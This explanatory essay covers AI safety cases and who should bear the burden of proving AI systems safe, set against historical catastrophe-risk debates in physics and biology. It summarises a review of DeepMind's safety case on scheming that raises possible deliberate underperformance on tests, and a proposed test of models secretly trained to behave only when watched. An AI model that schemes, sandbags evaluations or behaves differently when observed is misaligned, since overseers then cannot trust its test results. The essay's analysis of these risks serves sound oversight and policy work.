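In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases before deploying advanced systems. They described four kinds of argument that an AI would not cause a catastrophe, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer might argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the AI would behave well even though it could cause one. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that had proved trustworthy.

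Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument later that year. The developer lists the ways a model could cause a disaster, asks experts which capabilities each would require, and tests whether the model has them. The developer also leaves a margin for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and writes a new safety case when that margin runs out. The example objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 people below one in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a safety case would be sound.

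They add that a developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that most proposals for AI safety cases start the work too late in development. Aircraft engineers start building their argument when design begins and revise it until the aircraft is retired. Developers following the AI proposals would mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. The paper recommends also documenting earlier choices, such as whether the training data included information about dangerous weapons. It points out that the proposals justify safety cases by their use in aviation and nuclear power, and that this justification fails if developers produce the document without doing the engineering it is based on in those industries.

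*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers specify what an aircraft's components should do, but AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Developers therefore have to depend more on tests of the finished system, but they can still record what data they used, what dangers they expected and what they changed in response.

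Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI, and found three recurring weaknesses:

- Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some alternative without establishing that the alternative was safe.
- Many did not say how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence should be.
- At most a tenth of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring after release, even though developers keep updating their models.

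The review proposes reusable templates that require authors to name the comparison, set standards for the evidence and specify which changes call for a new assessment. These requirements would expose some gaps, but filling in a template can also become a clerical exercise. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases followed "the same, repetitive, mechanical format". The review covers published research, so its findings may not describe the documents that companies use privately.

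### Outsiders examine a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In outline, the argument was:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the required stealth or the required awareness.
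3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case, trying to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. DeepMind also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by its researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

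The reviewers' most important objection is to the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers cited two accidents in which a single bad change got past ordinary checks without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

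Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold, but CrowdStrike's error cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. That case is enough to refute a claim that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm deliberately, which would depend on what the model could change and whether it could identify a damaging change that the checks would miss.

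The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. The tests covered a limited range of tasks, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

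The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or published it only as research. They also praised the document as unusually explicit compared with other companies' public justifications. Because DeepMind had stated its premises, outsiders could identify the one most open to challenge.

### Reusing the safety case in another company

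Two of the reviewers then helped test whether a customer could use DeepMind's argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts who prepare the safety case and the manager who decides whether to accept it.

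DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. It relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. The reviewers had taken it to cover harms above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. Nobody had answered the objections to the original argument either. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's "inability argument" was really an argument about control measures, because it depended on people and systems to catch the model's misbehaviour.

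The team limited the agent to product development and added its own checks on the code and protections in the robots in case bad code got through. It still listed 18 defeaters, many of them open, and had no evidence that the new controls would work. So instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, the team considered whether to invest in the controls and gather more evidence. That is a sensible use of an incomplete safety case, which could justify further work without justifying a release.

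The Nimrod sign-off had shown that a manager can approve a document without understanding it, a problem the trial also addressed. Under the proposed method, managers must explain the argument in their own words, predict how it would change if some of the evidence proved wrong, and list what they do not understand. The team designed tests of this understanding but did not try them on anyone. Because the company was fictional, the trial shows that people can follow the method, but not that it leads to safer decisions.

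### How widely AI developers use safety cases

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) described AI developers' adoption of safety cases as limited and inconsistent, and the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI as contested. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by then, and several leading companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to safety cases in theirs. Some companies used safety cases or similar analyses to justify their safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. Even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents, so a safety case could stay unchanged after experience had contradicted it.

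By August 2026 some developers were publishing risk reports, which serve a similar purpose. But Barrett and colleagues found that none supplied customers with a safety case for the model as a component. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries routinely state the conditions under which a part is safe and what the buyer must do to maintain them. A company that builds a product on a frontier model has to work out both for itself.

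## How scientists judged experiments feared to be catastrophic

The safety case for the hospital robot rested on thousands of trials. Nobody can run such trials when a single failure would destroy the world. Physicists faced this problem before testing the first atomic bomb and before switching on two particle colliders. Each time, they argued from theory that the catastrophe could not happen, then went ahead. Biologists were more hesitant about splicing genes in the 1970s and about building mirror-image bacteria in the 2020s.

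### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, worried in 1942 that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that it would not happen.

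Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico. In outline, it was:

1. Fusion can spread through air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it.
2. Electrons in the hot air radiate energy away, and the surrounding air is too transparent to trap it.
3. At every temperature, the losses are greater than the gains.
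4. So any fusion that a bomb started would die out.

The third step depended on how readily nitrogen nuclei react, which nobody had measured. The three physicists assumed the worst case, that the nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then, at the most dangerous temperature, the air would have lost about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

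Assuming the worst about unknown quantities is sensible in a safety argument, but it does not protect against leaving something out. The report could not rule out the possibility that air might burn in some more complicated way. It called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Arthur Compton, who had overseen the early bomb research, later put a figure on the acceptable risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces it to his 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. Compton reportedly told Buck that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

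Kent doubts that anyone calculated such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he regarded a risk of that size as roughly the limit of what the war effort could justify. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's remark that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, though Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

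Everyone who raised the fear, assessed it or could have stopped the test was working on the bomb in secret, so no outsider could check their reasoning. Their conclusion was right. In 1979 two physicists at a US weapons laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if seawater held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does and the bomb had an explosive force of 20 million megatons.

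### Collisions on the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in print but mentioned another hypothetical danger, the strangelet, which he called "not plausible". Questions about strangelets then spread through the media, as Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*.

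A strangelet is a lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. Nobody has observed one. In the feared scenario, a collision produces a negatively charged strangelet that attracts ordinary nuclei, absorbs them and grows until it has consumed the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable and able to carry a negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make it. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against all three conditions.

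Brookhaven had Wilczek and three other physicists assess the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), they concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and saw no reason to delay RHIC. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, also judged RHIC safe, although *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that CERN could have benefited from a delay.

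Both groups also argued from astronomy that similar collisions had long been happening in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, a strangelet should have consumed the Moon by now. The Brookhaven group used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the risk from ten years of collisions at RHIC, much as the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after tests with no failures. The CERN group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, which would be higher if strangelets were destroying stars.

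RHIC's two beams met head-on, so some of the debris was almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, however, the debris flies off at high speed, and a strangelet might break up before it could grow. The Brookhaven group therefore calculated several bounds under more and less cautious assumptions. The table shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that bound |
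|---|---|---|
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The Moon, intermediate result | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

Both groups at first presented such bounds as reassuring enough by themselves. The Brookhaven group said an early bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their main bound allowed, the machine would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

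Kent objected that the US government would never have approved RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad for anyone averse to risk. The leader of the CERN group called it absurd to multiply the probability by the number of deaths. But Kent found that official policy on radiation was far stricter than the physicists had been. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. An equally strict rule for six billion people would allow a yearly risk of about one in a million billion.

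Some physicists and officials suggested comparing the risk from RHIC with the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which might be up to 1 in 100 million a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify imposing an avoidable one. He took more seriously the objection that he had ignored the benefits of the research, which might one day include a discovery that saves many lives. Such benefits could justify accepting the risk, but not calling it negligible.

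Kent's figure of 120 is an upper bound, compatible with no risk at all, and he did not claim that RHIC would kill anyone. He showed that evidence from the Moon and stars was not enough by itself to establish safety, so the case rested mainly on theory. The Brookhaven physicists accepted this, removed the reassuring phrases and said that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get new approval.

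### Black holes at CERN

The fear of black holes returned when CERN prepared to start a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and a collider might make microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed this.

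The cosmic-ray argument had a gap here too. A black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dead stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole.

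Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider assumed that Hawking was wrong to predict that tiny black holes evaporate, and calculated how quickly one trapped inside the Earth would grow. In some scenarios, it would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth suffered any noticeable effect. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be very old. Either way, the collider posed no significant danger.

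The work gave CERN a second argument that did not depend on black holes evaporating, although it still relied on calculations of how they form, slow down and grow. Mangano worked at CERN, which also decided when to start the collider. Opponents sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, but a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the physics.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

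Physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can only be the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the number it produces. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

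P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand is flawed, and if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. The table keeps the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed at one in a thousand and varies the rest.

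| Risk claimed by the argument | Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | Zero | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

Making the argument that an experiment is safe ten times more reliable cuts the overall risk tenfold, while lowering the claimed risk from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ leaves the overall risk almost unchanged.

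Flawed arguments are common enough to matter in judging whether an experiment is safe. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they were all scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 3 in 1,000.

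People make calculation errors even when a mistake could kill someone. Hospital staff, for example, get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Nuclear physicists made a serious error of theory in 1954, when they expected an American hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because they had assumed that one form of the lithium inside it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

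Nobody can measure P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which makes the formula hard to apply. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand only as an illustration. A mistake in the proof that a collider cannot make strangelets is not evidence that it will make them, and someone who finds the idea far-fetched could put the probability at one in a billion. The overall risk would then be hardly higher than the report's estimate. The formula therefore cannot establish that an experiment is dangerous, but it does show that a developer needs more than a very low risk estimate to meet the burden of persuasion.

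A better way to meet it is to add arguments that would not fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together. Kent saw this problem at RHIC, where the bounds from the Moon and stars also depended on theoretical assumptions about strangelets. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended that one team argue for safety and another look for flaws.

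Both colliders then ran for years without disaster. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

### Asilomar and the gene-splicing halt

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Gene splicing soon became much easier, and in 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. The letter had no legal force, but researchers generally complied.

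In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The safest experiments required little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones required sealed cabinets, special ventilation, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar but stricter rules for the researchers it funded.

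The first estimates of the risk from recombinant DNA were largely guesswork. But biologists could work in small steps and learn from each one, which nobody could do with a bomb that might ignite the air. They found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 they exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

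James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the alarm as unfounded. Others have criticised who took part. Most of the scientists who decided how much risk their neighbours should bear wanted to do the experiments, and *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports the complaint that Asilomar was exclusionary and gave the public little say.

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments and asked a panel of citizens to study them. The city passed its own safety rules the next year. The biotechnology company Biogen later built its pilot plant in Cambridge because the rules were consistent and enforceable.

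### Bacteria that do not exist yet

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

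The fear is that a mirror bacterium could evade natural defences because they depend on the shape of molecules. Immune systems might not recognise it, antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not infect it. It could still find food, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. If it escaped, it might spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

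On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

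In 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. That puts the burden of persuasion on anyone who wants to make it. The rule is close to the strict precautionary rule that Sunstein criticised as paralysing, but following it here means giving up less, because researchers can make mirror-image drugs, the most likely benefit, without making a living cell.

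The statement did not say who would judge the evidence or stop someone who ignored it. So far, funders have been the main check. Several in the United States have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on possible misuse. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations science and culture agency, recommended a global moratorium. But in February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on work that leads directly to mirror life.

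The evidence of danger is also incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The bacteria are less certain to escape the immune system, which already deals with sugars of both mirror-image forms on the surfaces of different microbes. Fady wants researchers to test this with laboratory experiments that would not bring anyone closer to a living mirror cell. Such tests could show that the fear is exaggerated, but to meet the standard in the 2025 statement they would have to cover far more than human immunity, since crops and wild species could also be at risk.

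In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the stepwise approach used for gene splicing would offer little protection against mirror life, because there are few reliable early warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They recommend that the United States promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so, and work with China on shared restraint.

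Biologists still disagree about how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell. No group is openly trying to build a mirror organism, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes a warning from the UN's scientific advisory board that laboratories have already made several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. The most disputed part is a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins. It would make some drugs easier to produce but also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept its use outside cells if researchers never put it into a living organism or synthetic cell.

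## Should AI developers have to prove that their systems are safe?

Biologists can give up mirror bacteria without losing much, because nobody has made any. Frontier AI, by contrast, is already on sale, millions of people rely on it, and companies keep releasing stronger models. Many people who fear it still want a similar rule, under which developers would have to show that a system is safe before building or releasing it.

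In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil (2023) argued that developers should have to supply evidence that their models are safe, and that a government body, or one that the government approves, should review it. Outside groups had begun testing models for dangerous abilities, and some people in the field thought that a company should be free to release a model if these testers found nothing wrong. Wasil objected that this puts the burden on the testers, since a model counts as safe whenever they fail to show that it is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues developed the idea the next year in *Affirmative safety*, the paper that suggested risk limits such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons.

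The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could plausibly cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence about their systems and can gather more at the lowest cost.
3. Developers take the profits, while everyone shares the risk.
4. When the evidence is inconclusive, waiting costs less than going ahead.
5. So developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and should wait until they have done so.

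The conclusion depends heavily on the claim about waiting. Someone who accepts the other premises but thinks delay has large downsides could favor only a burden of production, which would require developers to publish their tests but let them sell their systems in the meantime.

### Whether the danger is plausible

Sceptics reply that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should first give people a reason to expect one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a leading version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and object to treating it as a separate species that may become far more capable than people. If they are right, the usual mix of product rules, lawsuits and gradual correction may be enough to manage AI's risks.

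In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to design better successors, but Newport points out that futurists have been predicting this since the 1960s.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who worry about AI offer no standard argument to answer, and that the best-known book on the danger contains almost no empirical evidence. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether AI developers must prove that their systems are safe.

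Another objection to requiring proof of safety is historical. Governments usually let inventors go ahead and restricted products such as asbestos and the pesticide DDT only after seeing the damage. Until 1938, American law did not require proof that new drugs were safe. On this view, anyone who wants to treat AI differently must explain why. But leaded petrol was also sold under this approach, and the harm it caused is a reason not to wait for damage before acting.

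Newport's argument does not refute much of the first premise. A model that helped a novice make a contagious pathogen could do severe and irreversible harm without being superintelligent. The fact that nobody can build something today also does not show that nobody will soon. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the most dramatic predictions combine a claim about where AI is heading with one about how fast it will get there. A sceptic who doubts the predicted speed can still accept the predicted direction.

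Critics are right to complain about the lack of evidence, since there is no data on a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers try to fill the gap by provoking bad behaviour from models in the laboratory, but critics often dismiss the results as artificial. If a critic rejects theory because it lacks experimental support and also rejects the experiments because they are contrived, nobody could meet that burden of proof before the harm occurs.

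Developers' own statements also support requiring them to prove safety. *Affirmative safety* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These are opinions, and a company may gain from making its product sound powerful. Still, developers who say their product could kill everyone have little reason to object when a regulator asks for evidence that it won't.

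One way to settle who goes first is to divide the burden into two stages.

| Stage | Who must show what | How strongly | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger in principle | Critics: a plausible way that a type of system could do severe harm | Credible evidence, which may be theoretical | Developers go ahead |
| Safety in practice | The developer: that a particular system keeps the risk below a set limit | A standard that depends on how bad the harm would be | The developer waits |

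Under this rule, a critic's study of liver cells took the bread preservative off the shelves. Nuclear power shows why the rule is reasonable. Someone who had never heard of a chain reaction could fairly ask why a pile of uranium was dangerous. Once physicists had explained the danger, reactor builders should have had to provide evidence of safety without anyone waiting for a disaster.

Critics' burden of proof has to be light enough for people outside the company to meet. Under the American chemicals law of 1976, officials needed evidence of danger before they could order the tests that would have produced that evidence. But critics should also have to specify which systems they think are dangerous. Evidence that an AI agent might escape its developer's control does not justify imposing the same burden of proof on the maker of transcription software.

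### Who has the evidence, and who gains

A developer can test a model before anyone else sees it, inspect its internal workings and check what data it was trained on. But it may not look for dangers or report the ones it finds. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine how drug law deals with this problem. They explain that companies run more tests when a regulator demands stronger evidence than the companies would demand of themselves. Drug companies also make most of their money from new products, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one.

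That incentive works only if officials can see the tests. Carpenter and Ezell found that AI developers were reluctant to share information, disclosed it inconsistently and might not record some of their internal testing. Oversight can also take a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to complete promised studies once a product is on sale. In 2008 it approved a group of new drugs whose makers promised 85 further studies, and by 2013 the makers had fulfilled only 26 of those promises.

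Developers also lack some of the evidence needed to prove safety. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model knows more than the model's developer about its patients and the doctors who use the tool. So the developer should have to show what the model can do and how its safeguards work, while the hospital should have to show that the finished tool is safe for its patients.

AI developers profit while others share the risk, but users benefit too, often for little money, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developers' staff. Even so, people who accept a danger for themselves have no right to impose it on others. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether it accepts the risk.

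### The cost of waiting

People also suffer when a useful product arrives late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could be worse than delaying a medicine, because a single model can help to read scans, match patients to clinical trials and find flaws in software. Its absence could slow the whole economy. Unlike large companies, start-ups and university laboratories cannot afford lawyers and long delays.

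Customers keep using the old AI model while officials examine the new one, so a six-month delay means they lose six months of the new model's improvements. That loss can be large when models improve quickly, and some patients may die because of it, but it is much smaller than the value of AI as a whole. It is smaller still if hospitals and businesses need years to change how they work.

This loss has to be weighed against the harm that the delay might prevent. Arrow and Fisher showed for wild land that waiting has extra value when people will learn something in the meantime and could not undo the damage. Those conditions fit an engineered pandemic, but not a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because its developer can correct the fault quickly. This reasoning therefore supports a strict burden of proof for irreversible harms, while lighter rules can cover ordinary faults.

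Some critics would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation for every kind of harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many industries are subject to both approval rules and lawsuits, so a government need not choose between them. Lawsuits are also little use after a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued.

Less careful rivals pose a harder problem. Suppose that a careful company would build a powerful system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a year of extra research would halve that chance. A careless competitor's system would have a 5 per cent chance. If the law delays only the careful company, and q is the probability that the competitor then gets there first, the overall risk is

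0.5% × (1 − q) + 5% × q.

This is below the original 1 per cent only if q is less than about 11 per cent. The calculation assumes that only the first system matters. It shows that a rule can increase the danger if it binds careful developers but not careless ones.

The severity of the problem depends on whether governments can hold the competitor to the same rules. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it, according to Carpenter and Ezell, but a developer might move to a country with weaker rules. They also describe an encouraging precedent in drug regulation, where Europe used to be laxer than the United States but moved towards the stricter American model over time. The precedent has limits, because the FDA could keep unapproved European drugs out of American pharmacies, whereas a dangerous AI built abroad could do harm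 in any country.

### Whether a burden nobody can meet is a ban

A reader of Wasil's post objected that requiring developers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would amount to a ban on AI, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. The reader thought that applying the requirement less literally would be little better. Companies might file thousands of pages to satisfy a government bureau, so that only firms with compliance departments could develop AI. Or officials might ask for proof of something narrow and largely unrelated to catastrophe, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

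Fewer systems would fail to meet the burden of proof than the objection implies. The developer of a weak model can meet it by showing that the model lacks the abilities needed to do severe harm. Only a system that might have those abilities needs a further argument that its developer can control it, and there isn't enough evidence to support that argument.

*Affirmative safety* suggests a test that could provide further evidence. Researchers would prepare 100 models and secretly train some of them to follow instructions only when they detect that someone is watching. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings, using cases in which all 100 give the same answers. Passing many such tests would give the developer evidence that ordinary questioning could not provide. But *Affirmative safety* conceded in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not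 yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. For the most capable systems, the burden of proof would then have amounted to a ban until the science improved. Wasil accepted that consequence, writing that people should err on the side of caution until companies could prove safety.

The objection is right that the requirement would in effect ban dangerous systems, but this does not show that such a ban is wrong. Drug law also bans every drug whose maker cannot show that it works. A ban becomes unreasonable if no evidence could lift it, or if researchers can get the necessary evidence only by studying the systems it forbids. Drug regulators address the second problem by allowing small trials before sales. An AI regulator could similarly permit research on a contained model while prohibiting its release.

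The regulator must also say what evidence would be enough. In 2026 the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models, and the company shut the models down because it had no other way to enforce the restriction. Fable later returned with new safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval but considers the informal process worse, because the FDA at least has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge.

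### A treaty, a prohibition and a plan for resilience

A burden of proof matters most to people who are unsure how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, are sure of the danger, and argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's. On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares said that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, which makes the systems hard to predict, and that humanity would get no second attempt.

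Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on the research, with no case-by-case review. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they respond to the point about reckless rivals by calling for monitoring and enforcement, and they find some precedent for this in weapons treaties. They do not expect monitoring to work forever. One solution they consider is making people smarter, so that someone can work out how to give AI the right goals.

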